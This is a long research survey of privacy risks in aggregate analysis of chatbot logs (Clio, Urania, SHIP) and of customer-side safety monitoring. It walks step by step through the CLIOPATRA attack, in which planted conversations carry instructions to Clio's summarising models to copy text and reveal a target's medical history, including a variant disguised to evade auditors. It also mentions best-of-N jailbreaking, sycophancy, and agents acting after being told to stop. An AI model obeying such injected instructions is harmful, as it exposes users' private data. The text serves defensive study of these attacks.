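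If a hospital has already found the error in its own logs, a staff member could share an example without these methods by writing a fictional exchange that reproduces the mistake and contains no patient's details.

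## Attacks and audits: whether summaries leak

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's cluster descriptions for private details when nobody was trying to extract any. Annamalai and colleagues showed that an attack they call CLIOPATRA can sometimes make a description repeat a private fact from someone else's conversation. In the attack, an outsider adds a few dozen conversations to the collection being summarized.

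### How planted conversations expose a real one

Suppose David tells a chatbot that he is 47, has a history of lung cancer and is having trouble breathing. A colleague who knows David's age and has noticed his trouble breathing wants to find out what illness he has.

1. The colleague writes a message about a 47-year-old man who has trouble breathing, so that Clio is likely to group it with David's conversation.
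2. The message also contains instructions aimed at the models inside Clio. One tells the model that summarises each conversation to copy the message unchanged. Another tells the model that describes each group to include any medical history.
3. The colleague sends the message 49 times, using as many accounts as necessary.
4. Clio drops any group with fewer than 50 conversations. If David's conversation joins the planted ones, the group has 50 and its description appears in the report. If not, the group disappears.
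5. The colleague looks for a description that mentions a 47-year-old man with breathing trouble, and reads off the disease.

The minimum cluster size is meant to hide David, but here it helps the colleague, because any group that appears must contain at least one conversation the colleague didn't write.

The attack works best when the attacker knows the minimum group size. Annamalai and colleagues set it at 50 and argue that outsiders could work out the real figure, because Clio reads 50 summaries from each group and the smallest group in one of Anthropic's published examples had 51 members. An attacker who doesn't know the minimum can plant extra copies, but the attack then succeeds less often. The attacker also has to see the report, so if only the developer's staff can read it, the attack requires a curious employee as well as an outsider.

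### How often it worked

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's. They had Claude write 100 medical conversations based on invented patients, each with one of 47 diseases, then placed each conversation among 1,000 public WildChat conversations and attacked it. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, as well as the list of diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same facts but no report, guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time.

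They repeated the test with four families of models running Clio. In one version, the attacker always named a disease, guessing when the report gave no clue. In the other, the attacker answered only when a text search found a matching description that named a disease.

| Models running Clio | Correct when always answering | Targets answered when allowed to abstain | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
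| Qwen 3 | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figures differ because they come from different settings. When the attacker always answers, its success rate is 39% with Claude and 81% with Qwen. The 65% figure matches the share of Qwen targets for which the cautious attacker gave an answer. With Qwen, the success rate was close to 100% when the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one. Qwen leaked the most partly because its first summaries kept far more detail (see the section on clustered summaries).

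The 39% for Claude includes lucky guesses, so the cautious attacker's results are a better measure of what leaked. With Claude, that attacker named a disease for 17 of the 100 patients and was right every time, while guessing would have been right for about four of those 17. The attacker also knows which answers to trust, and 17 certain answers may be more useful to a blackmailer than 39 doubtful ones.

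The attack also works on other secrets, such as API keys, which are passwords that let software use a paid service. In one test, users gave the model a key and asked it to build an app for a named company. The attacker knew the company and the type of app, and extracted the key from 56 of 100 conversations when Clio ran on Claude. In the other 44, Clio's first summary dropped the key. The users' messages had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably helped the attacker.

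### Larger collections

The attack gets harder as the collection grows, because the planted messages are less likely to end up with the target's conversation. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker got an answer for 26% of targets in a collection of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000, and all the answers were still correct.

That 2% is two of the 100 invented patients, so the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. The attacker has to plant a new set of messages for each target, so one attack would not expose 2,000 people out of 100,000. Someone who knows five of a patient's symptoms could guess the disease about half the time anyway. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy has to hold for every user, including unusual ones, and that confidently extracting even a few people's illnesses is a serious breach. They call versions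 of Clio that analyse only 1,000 or 10,000 conversations inherently unsafe.

### Why the automated auditor missed the leaks

Clio's last safeguard is a model that scores descriptions for privacy. Annamalai and colleagues left it out of their main tests and tried it separately on 163 descriptions from which the attack had confidently extracted a disease. They ran the check once with a model from the same family as those used in the rest of Clio and once with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither flagged any of the descriptions. More than half got the top score of 5.

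The scoring model's stated reasons for its high scores were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common details. This is reasonable under its instructions, since a stranger couldn't identify David from "a 47-year-old man with trouble breathing and a history of lung cancer". But his colleague can, and the auditor has no information about what a reader already knows.

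A human reviewer might notice that one man's medical history doesn't belong in a report on general trends. Annamalai and colleagues therefore wrote a disguised version of the attack, which makes the description look like a request for a paper on covid-19 and a second disease, the one the target has. Personal details such as age then appeared in at most 15% of the descriptions, and the answers the attacker got were still always right. With Claude, the disguised attack got an answer for 25% of targets, compared with 26% without the disguise.

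### Attacking a system with a formal guarantee

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania, which writes its descriptions from noisy keyword counts. They made the test hard for Urania by using a keyword list that included every possible disease and by keeping groups of any size. The table shows what share of the cautious attacker's answers were correct.

| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
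|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

At ε = 25, noise often put a random disease into the description, so the attacker couldn't tell real answers from false ones. None of the four results was clearly better than guessing from five symptoms.

Urania's proof doesn't explain this success. At ε = 25, the guarantee allows one conversation to make a report up to 72 billion times as likely, so it rules out almost nothing, and a better attack might still work. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that such large values would probably give inadequate protection in the worst case.

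A small ε limits how much an attacker can learn from a report. Changing David's disease means removing one conversation and adding another, so at ε = 1 a report can multiply the attacker's odds of identifying the right disease by at most e², or about 7.4. An attacker who starts out 22% sure can become at most 68% sure, apart from a negligible amount for δ. This limit holds no matter how many conversations the attacker plants or what instructions they contain, but it assumes David discussed his illness in only one conversation.

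Urania loses most topics well before ε gets that low. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that keeps much more. The analyst first lists the questions the report should answer, such as which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. A language model then decides what to record about each conversation, in this case the symptom and the test. For each of these, the system builds a tree of categories from topics that enough conversations share to pass a noisy threshold and likely ones that a model suggests. It sorts the conversations into these categories and uses noisy counts to generate an artificial table with similar patterns.

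Chen and colleagues then had a model answer factual questions about 838,000 WildChat conversations using only what each method released. At ε = 1, it got 63% right with SHIP's table, 45% with the next best method and 6% with Urania's summaries. SHIP did slightly worse at ε = 10, with 59%, so noise probably wasn't its main source of error on a collection that large.

SHIP was built to answer such questions, unlike Urania. The reference answers also used three-level category lists, as SHIP does, which may have favoured it. Chen and colleagues didn't test how well SHIP finds patterns that nobody asked about, and its guarantee, like Urania's, covers a single conversation. For questions known in advance, though, the results weaken the argument that formal guarantees sacrifice too much usefulness.

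### Testing with planted markers

Planted text can also help a system's owner look for leaks. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted markers in 3,000 artificial conversations, using invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases. Each conversation had a 60% chance of receiving a marker. An ordinary program grouped the conversations, and Mehta counted the groups whose descriptions repeated a marker word for word.

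When the descriptions quoted example conversations, they leaked at least one marker from 50 of the 52 groups that contained markers. Mehta says one should expect this from quotation. When Mehta dropped groups of fewer than 25 conversations and used a program to remove text that looked like personal details, no markers leaked.

That program also had patterns for recognising the markers, so the result is weak evidence about secrets in forms those patterns don't cover. Mehta tested the two safeguards only together, so we don't know how much each contributed. The test also counts only exact copies. If a summary contained "kidney infection" in place of the medical term, CLIOPATRA would succeed but *CanaryBench* would record no leak.

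The safeguards reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The 22 missing groups contained only about 7% of the markers, so they probably held a similar share of the conversations. Losing them might not matter to a developer ranking common uses, but a new fault could easily appear first in a group that small.

A customer could run this kind of check before sending each report, for example by planting conversations about an invented project and searching the descriptions for its name and for paraphrases. It would need to repeat the check whenever it changed models. Liu and colleagues point out that the same instructions may stop working as a safeguard with a later version of the model.

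### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial audit

In August 2026, Anthropic published the cluster descriptions from three outside studies of Claude, so anyone can now read some of the system's output (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a threat model that defines the kind of attacker the released data should withstand and what counts as a successful attack.

Anthropic bases its attacker on the "motivated intruder" from British data protection guidance, a competent person who wants to identify somebody and will use any public source. It assumes this person also knows how the system works and has the most capable AI models available. An attack succeeds if it links an identifiable person or small group to a conversation, or reveals a sensitive fact about them. It also succeeds if it links an organisation to something the organisation hasn't made public, such as an unannounced product.

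Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which studies privacy mainly by attacking systems. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if needed. According to Anthropic, the auditors identified no users and found no violation of the threat model.

The auditors linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Its users' conversations contained phrases from the software, and the cluster's description kept enough of that wording to identify the project. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, because the auditors couldn't connect the project's users to any identifiable person or organisation. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the auditors' method on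 future releases itself.

The auditors' failure to identify anyone is meaningful because AI agents have identified people from less heavily processed data. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 anonymised interviews about how people use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports 43 verified matches across all 1,250 interviews, or 3.4%, although the dataset has no list of real names to confirm them against. An interview transcript contains many details about one person's work that narrow the search, while a cluster description keeps only what many people have in common.

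The auditors started from finished clusters. In Anthropic's threat model, the attacker is an outsider who works only from published data, and Anthropic doesn't mention any planted conversations in its account of the audit. So although the audit is good evidence about what a reader can learn from this release, it provides almost none about whether CLIOPATRA would work on the real system.

### Whether planting is practical

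Anthropic considered planted conversations and judged them possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. Attackers wouldn't know what question the researchers were asking or when to plant their messages, because Anthropic announces the period a study covers only afterwards. The messages would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster big enough to report, and get past both automated and human review.

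Annamalai and colleagues answer several of these points. Attackers can send extra copies to allow for sampling, reword them to avoid duplicate filters, and use the disguised version to get past reviewers. Sending a few thousand messages would also be easy compared with an operation described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which they cite. That single operation to copy Claude's abilities used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and by Anthropic's count made over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

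However, extra copies make each attempt less likely to work. The model that describes a group reads only 50 of its summaries, so if the attacker plants 1,000 messages, David's summary has about a 5% chance of being read. More importantly, the attacker can't make Anthropic sample David's conversation. If a study sampled one conversation in 100, the attack would fail 99% of the time because David's conversation wouldn't be in the sample. If the attack worked on 2% of the targets that were sampled, as in the test with 100,000 conversations, it would succeed about once in 5,000 attempts.

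Anthropic's argument is stronger for occasional studies of a random sample. But sampling and secrecy about dates protect people only when the operator uses them, and the 2024 paper presented Clio's design as private in itself. Damien Desfontaines, whose work on reporting unlisted groups is discussed in the theory section, makes this criticism in the blog post *Research highlight*. Specialists have known for decades that attackers can defeat minimum group sizes by adding their own records, and the 2024 paper overlooked this. Desfontaines thinks companies should have to justify privacy claims as cryptographers justify security claims, by stating exactly which attackers a system can resist.

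Desfontaines also concedes that Clio, as Anthropic was using it at the time, may not have needed differential privacy, partly because the company wasn't publishing the results. Anthropic has since published some results, which weakens that argument, but it has also published the kind of threat model Desfontaines asked for.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic is defending its own product. Peter Kairouz, one of CLIOPATRA's three authors, works at Google and helped create Urania and SHIP. Desfontaines runs a privacy consultancy.

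### When a customer runs the tool

Most of the conditions that make the attack impractical against Anthropic's studies would change if a company analysed its own conversations and sent a report to the vendor.

| | Anthropic's published studies | A customer's weekly report |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations analysed | About 250,000 per study, sampled from many more | Perhaps a few thousand, and probably all of them |
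| Who can add conversations | Anyone who opens an account | Staff, or anyone if the chatbot serves the public |
| Dates | Unknown until publication | Known in advance |
| What readers know about the users | That they use Claude | Which organisation they belong to |
| Later reports | New samples from other periods | Mostly the same people |
| Human reviewers | Can't read the conversations | Can read them if the customer kept them |

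A few thousand conversations is within the range that Annamalai and colleagues call inherently unsafe. If the customer analyses all of them, the target's conversation is always included.

Staff accounts offer some protection. If each employee has one account tied to their real identity, and the tool counts people instead of conversations, David's colleague would need 48 accomplices for 49 planted messages to count separately. This doesn't help a bank whose chatbot answers the public. It might also fail if somebody hid the instructions in a document that many staff asked the model to summarise, which Annamalai and colleagues didn't test.

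Asking questions with fixed answers removes the free text that the attack relies on. Annamalai and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT, which sorts conversations under preset labels and reports only results that cover at least 100 users, gives an attacker less to exploit. They think planted conversations could still push a rare label over the minimum, though they haven't tested this. Adding noise to the counts would address that problem.

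Summaries are more likely to leak trade secrets than David's illness, and they could do so without an attack. The open-source project that the Imperial auditors recognised shows how this could happen. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the same method would expose a company's internal tool, because many unrelated people would have to use the tool and the studies excluded business customers. Neither condition protects the carmaker. If 500 of its engineers use the same in-house program for simulating batteries, a description could include the program's distinctive terms, and the vendor would already know whose program it was. Raising the minimum from 50 users to 200 wouldn't keep those terms out, and neither would differential privacy for each engineer.

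Anthropic and its critics argue mostly about protecting individuals, and neither side's safeguards would reliably keep the carmaker's program secret. Someone who knows what is confidential has to read the report before it leaves the company. An automated auditor might help if it had a list of secret projects and a list of what the vendor already knew, but the auditors in these tests had neither.

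Readers can sometimes infer information about a deleted line from the lines that remain. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. If the carmaker deletes its largest topic and the remaining lines add up to 82%, the vendor learns that a secret topic accounts for 18% of the traffic. Merging the topic into a larger "other" category would make its share harder to infer.

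Regular reports can also reveal when something changed. Anthropic says that comparing its studies wouldn't help an attacker much, because each uses a new sample from a different period, and that it would reconsider if it began following the same users over time. A weekly report comes very close to following the same users. If "draft redundancy letters" first appears in March, the vendor learns about a plan the company may not have announced to staff, even though the line identifies no employee.

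Unlike Anthropic's reviewers, the customer's reviewers can open the conversations behind a suspicious line. The disguised attack may produce a harmless description, but anyone who opens the group will find dozens of similar messages containing instructions for the model that writes the report.

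## Observation of live traffic: what aggregates have told developers

Tests on invented or public conversations can measure how accurate a summary is and how much private information it leaks, but not whether a developer learns anything from it worth acting on. Studies that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published of their own users' conversations partly answer that question. Most of this evidence comes from consumer chat, the traffic developers could already see best.

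### Counting what people ask for

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had language models sort ChatGPT messages into fixed categories. The sample covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, and the researchers read none of them. They ran some of the analysis in a "data clean room", which United Nations University describes as a secure environment that accepts only pre-approved queries and returns results only for groups of at least 100 users.

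The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. Fixed categories make such a trend easy to follow because their boundaries don't change, while Clio's clusters shift from one run to the next. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages, although an earlier analysis of online forums had found that therapy and companionship were the top use of generative AI.

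Fixed categories also hide distinctions their designers didn't think to make. A later paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), studied conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It applied OpenAI's categories to make the results comparable, and also used a program that finds topics without a preset list. The paper objects that the official categories reflect what the company considers important. "Practical guidance", for example, covers both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice. The paper also notes that when a company's own models sort the conversations, the same vendor supplies both the product and the tool that measures its use. Anthropic's studies have this weakness too, since Claude labels Claude's conversations.

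OpenAI's headline results describe what people want from ChatGPT and include very little about what it gets wrong. The method can use a fixed question about mistakes as easily as one about topics, provided a model can recognise the mistake.

### Google's study of image requests

Google's Recorder system had already produced counts from live data with a formal privacy guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) extended this to descriptions of groups of conversations. The researchers ran Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people had asked for new or edited images. This produced about 830 clusters, each with figures for 21 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting.

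Nearly 80% of the conversations about social media trends involved people in the picture, while jokes and meme formats were among the rarest requests. Users in these conversations were about twice as likely to start over with nearly the same prompt as to ask for a small change.

The privacy guarantee is far stronger than in Urania's earlier tests on public data. The total ε for everything the study published is at most 0.04 per conversation, with δ = 0, so including one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most about 4%. For someone with 50 conversations in the period, the total ε is at most 2. In the earlier tests, Urania lost more than 90% of topics at a total ε of 5.

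Random sampling probably explains much of the difference. If each conversation has a probability q of entering the sample, and the analysis of the sample satisfies differential privacy at ε, the guarantee for everyone who might have been in the sample is

ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

With a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, an analysis at ε = 3.7 gives an overall guarantee of about ε = 0.04. Google can use such a low rate because a tiny fraction of its traffic is still millions of conversations, and the noise is small relative to groups of that size. At the same rate, a hospital with 5,000 conversations a month would have about five to analyze.

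The study also shows that developers may learn little about quality from such a report. Urania analyzed the prompts and conversations but not the images. Google can learn from a cluster called "Visualizing Complex Organic Chemistry Structures and Reactions" that people ask for diagrams of molecules, but not whether the diagrams are right. A high rate of starting over might mean that users were unhappy with the first image, or that they enjoyed seeing another version.

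One multiple-choice question that is more useful to developers asks what kind of change the user wanted. One option is fixing a factual error, such as a wrong chemical structure. A rising share for that answer would be a useful warning, though it would count only the errors that users noticed.

The study was also not a good test of whether Urania finds unforeseen uses. Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept only those recreational clusters that matched trends they had already seen in the press, on social media or in blog posts. These made up nearly half of the published clusters (375 of roughly 830). Nobody could check the labels against the conversations, and the researchers call their results "directional" rather than precise.

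### Abuse that no single conversation revealed

Anthropic has had more success finding patterns it had not foreseen, but with fewer privacy protections. In late September 2024 it found a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce spam for search engines. Clio had shown a large cluster in which many accounts asked for keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, and only the pattern across accounts revealed the network.

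Tamkin and colleagues describe two similar cases. In one, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play from Claude. In the other, a few high-traffic accounts were reselling access. Some of these operations used formats that would have evaded text matching, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

These cases are good evidence that grouping conversations can reveal abuse that checks on single conversations miss. They are poor evidence for sharing aggregates alone, because in its safety work Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it. In all three cases, staff investigated further before Anthropic removed anyone.

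With the usual protections on, the spam cluster would probably still have appeared, because it involved many accounts. But an analyst would have seen only a large group of requests for search keywords, which honest marketing staff also make. The analyst couldn't have checked whether the accounts were connected. The resellers might not have appeared, because they used only a few accounts.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected harm when it was especially unsure what to expect. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by itself. The company had tested the model for risks beforehand but didn't think it could anticipate them all. After the launch, Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Clio grouped them. Safety staff used the results to refine their safeguards and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues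 don't name any harm that the earlier tests had missed, so it's hard to tell how much the monitoring added.

In the months before the 2024 US elections, Clio grouped conversations about American politics, and Anthropic staff looked through the clusters for new kinds of harm. Many clusters covered harmless uses, such as explaining how the political system works. Others led staff to run Clio again, read some conversations and remove accounts. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited.

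### Mistakes in the safety filters

Clio's most useful safety result for a closed deployment may be its list of errors in Anthropic's own classifiers, the filters that flag conversations that look harmful. To find these errors, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude separately give each conversation in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

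The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so one accounts for about half of the variance in the other. The researchers were more interested in the clusters where the measures disagreed.

Some harmless clusters had high flag rates. The filters often flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain the kind of personal details that also appear in attempts to track someone. The filters also misclassified questions about network security as hacking, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as dangerous.

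Other clusters had high concern scores but low flag rates. The filters often missed sexually explicit text when users asked Claude to translate it. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster about "unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused requests that the filters missed.

A customer could make the comparison without sending any conversations, because it needs only a cluster name and two averages. A hospital might report that its filter flags 20% of questions about overdoses on the emergency ward, with an average concern score close to 1. The developer would then know which filter to fix and could write its own test questions about overdoses.

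However, Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the correct answer, and that score also came from a language model. If the score and the filters both miss some kind of harm, the comparison won't reveal it. Claude's scores agreed well with human reviewers' (see the section on controlled tests), but the customer would want to check that for its own subject by reading a sample.

### Using aggregates to correct a model

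Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closest to showing that aggregates can help correct a model. The study looked at sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when it shouldn't. For example, Claude might tell someone their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side of the story.

Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader judged Claude to have been sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality.

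Anthropic decided to work on sycophancy in conversations about relationships, the topic with the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations and, by the study's percentages, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic could not have seen this from the 9% average sycophancy rate alone, and would have chosen spirituality if it had compared only the rates for each topic.

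Anthropic then looked for causes and found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic concluded that pushback, combined with hearing only one side, made it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

The published figures support only part of this diagnosis. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy by 9 percentage points and is 6 points more common in relationship conversations, the extra pushback adds only about half a point to the sycophancy rate in those conversations. That leaves almost all of the gap between 25% and 9% unexplained. Pushback might increase sycophancy more in relationship conversations than elsewhere, or one-sided accounts might be the main problem. Asking the grader another question, such as whether the user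 was describing a quarrel with someone absent, could help distinguish these explanations without anyone reading a conversation.

Anthropic produced training material from only a partial diagnosis. It identified the ways people pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations around them. During training, Claude wrote two answers to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well the answers followed Anthropic's written principles for the model.

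To check the result, Anthropic searched real conversations that users had sent it through a feedback button for cases in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new models part of each conversation as if they had written the earlier answers themselves, which makes it harder for them to respond differently. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

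Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training material, because many other things changed between the two models. Its staff also used shared conversations to check some of the grader's judgements by hand. A developer with only the percentages could still have chosen relationships as the target and written the artificial conversations. But it would have had to trust an unchecked grader or ask customers to check it, and customers would have had to run the final test on their own logs.

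### Letting outside researchers ask the questions

In those studies, the company that held the conversations also chose the questions and could revise them. A developer that depends on its customers' reports would be in a weaker position, closer to that of three research groups that worked with Anthropic in 2026: a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions for Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) and received aggregates from about 250,000 conversations, but never saw the conversations. Imperial College's privacy audit covered these results.

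The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted.

The Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. This may be true, but Claude rated both the user's mood and its own behaviour. If a conversation seemed friendly overall, Claude might have marked both sides as warm, and the researchers couldn't open any conversations to check.

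METR studied coding sessions from a period that included a model release, so it could compare the old and new models. For each task, it compared Claude's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI with the time it took using different Claude models. Early results suggest that newer models save users considerably more time. This is the closest the pilot came to checking an improvement with aggregates from live use, though people may also bring different tasks to a better model.

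METR also tested Claude's estimates without reading the sessions, by using data from an earlier study in which developers' completion times were known. Claude's estimates correlated with the actual times. Developers of other graders could run the same test wherever they have examples with known answers. However, estimates can correlate with actual times and still all be too high, which would exaggerate the time saved.

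The pilot's main lesson on method was that results depend heavily on how a question is worded. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, but this didn't reveal every badly worded question.

Anthropic withdrew one of the Oxford group's questions because its staff strongly suspected that a mistake in the wording had led Claude to describe the clusters misleadingly. They could not confirm this without reading the conversations.

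A question can also produce false results if it requires an answer that the conversation doesn't contain. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking Claude for each user's attitude to running. Claude might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting down. Questions about harm are more dangerous, because the invented answers look like evidence of faults. Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", and a cluster's name tends to reflect its most worrying members. Anthropic therefore warns against using open-ended clusters to estimate how common a harm is.

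A developer working through customers would have the same trouble with each one. If forty banks each had to approve a revised question, the developer might get only one or two attempts a year. It would waste fewer of them if each bank's staff first tested the wording on conversations they can read.

Before handing over the results, Anthropic also reviewed every cluster by hand and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study, not counting the withdrawn question. It withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards but kept most descriptions of what they had attempted. It passed the aggregated signs of misuse to its safety team but hasn't said whether the team could act on them without looking at accounts.

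### The record against the five uses

| Use | Strongest result from live traffic | What it needed besides aggregates |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring known patterns | The shift to non-work use of ChatGPT; sycophancy rates by subject | For sycophancy, some readable conversations to check the grader |
| Finding unforeseen patterns | The spam network; résumés that set off safety filters | For spam, links to accounts; for résumés, possibly nothing |
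| Catching rare severe events | None | Checks on individual conversations |
| Diagnosing causes | The link between pushback and sycophancy | A better explanation of why relationships were so much worse |
| Checking that a fix worked | Half as much sycophancy in Opus 4.7 | Real conversations that users had agreed to share |

The empty result for rare events is unsurprising, since Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding them. Clio can also miss harm that someone spreads over several requests to different models, because no single conversation shows their intent.

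Aggregates can still help indirectly, by showing where filters fail. A filter checks conversations one at a time, so it can catch a single lethal answer that no cluster would contain. Anthropic used Clio to find subjects that its filters handled badly. A customer could run the filter on its own machines, deal with individual alarms itself, and send the developer only the subjects on which the filter seems to fail.

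There is much less evidence about business use. Anthropic's 2026 pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, and OpenAI's study left out business and education accounts. For safety investigations, Anthropic ran Clio on some of the API traffic it received directly, but excluded trusted organisations with zero retention. The 2024 paper gives no results from API traffic.

Usage can differ a great deal even between two consumer chatbots. Building websites and mobile apps accounted for more than 10% of Claude conversations in Clio's 2024 sample, while Chatterji and colleagues found that all computer programming made up a relatively small share of ChatGPT use. A hospital's use of AI is likely to differ from both much more than they differ from each other.

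## Case reports: monitoring data held by the customer, 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each built a system that searches conversations stored by the customer for signs of misuse and sends alerts. Both systems let a business keep its conversations while the developer's software reads them, as a customer-run reporting tool might, but neither produces usage totals. Nearly all the evidence comes from the two companies, their customers and the trade press. It shows what the companies designed and which terms large customers accepted, but not how well either system works.

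### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model, and Fable adds safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. On every platform that offered the models, Anthropic required all prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days. The requirement applied even to businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), whose text Anthropic would otherwise have discarded after replying.

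Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that judges each prompt and then discards it might block 299 of 300 variations without connecting them. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many small tasks. The rule followed an internal report, finished by April, on how changes to Anthropic's retention policies could improve its safeguards.

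Suppose someone steals an API key from a programmer at a bank. Over a week, the thief uses it to ask Claude how to identify the software on a payment company's servers, how a known flaw in that software works, and how to write a program that tries many logins. Each question could come from a security researcher.

Under the June rule, Anthropic held all of this text if the bank bought access from it directly. When automated systems flagged the pattern, a reviewer from a small approved group could open the conversations, and a tamper-proof log recorded the access. Anthropic deleted the other conversations after 30 days. An investigator would want the developer to have the full text of the flagged conversations, but many banks could not allow it.

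Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* objected that Anthropic's data retention policy overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated. It also pointed out that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of its safeguards. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Microsoft also balked at the policy.

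The change was especially awkward for customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, some of whom had chosen it to keep their data within Amazon. InfoQ (2026) reported that these customers had to turn on data sharing with Anthropic to use the new models. Three days after the release, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw both models, citing a US export-control directive. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the retention rule still in force. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warned people in those fields to consider the rule before giving the model another sensitive document.

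### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). Axios contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger. Its example, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, was a set of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. OpenAI also wants to catch AI agents that exceed their authority, for instance by continuing to act after the user tells them to stop. The companies disagreed about whether the developer had to hold the text to find such cases.

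If the thief had used the bank's OpenAI account instead, the case would go like this:

1. The bank keeps the prompts and answers in storage that it controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems read related requests together and detect the pattern.
3. The bank receives the full alert, looks up the conversations in its own systems, and discovers the stolen key.
4. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, perhaps "cyberattack, high", and decides whether to restrict the account.
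5. If the bank wants to appeal or help with an investigation, it chooses what to send OpenAI.

OpenAI says its staff can't see the conversations even after an alert. That protects the bank, but it means OpenAI may have to act on a label it can't check. If the bank had hired testers to attack its own systems, their conversations might trigger an alert with the same category and severity as the thief's. The bank would then have to explain the testers' activity, possibly by revealing details of its defences.

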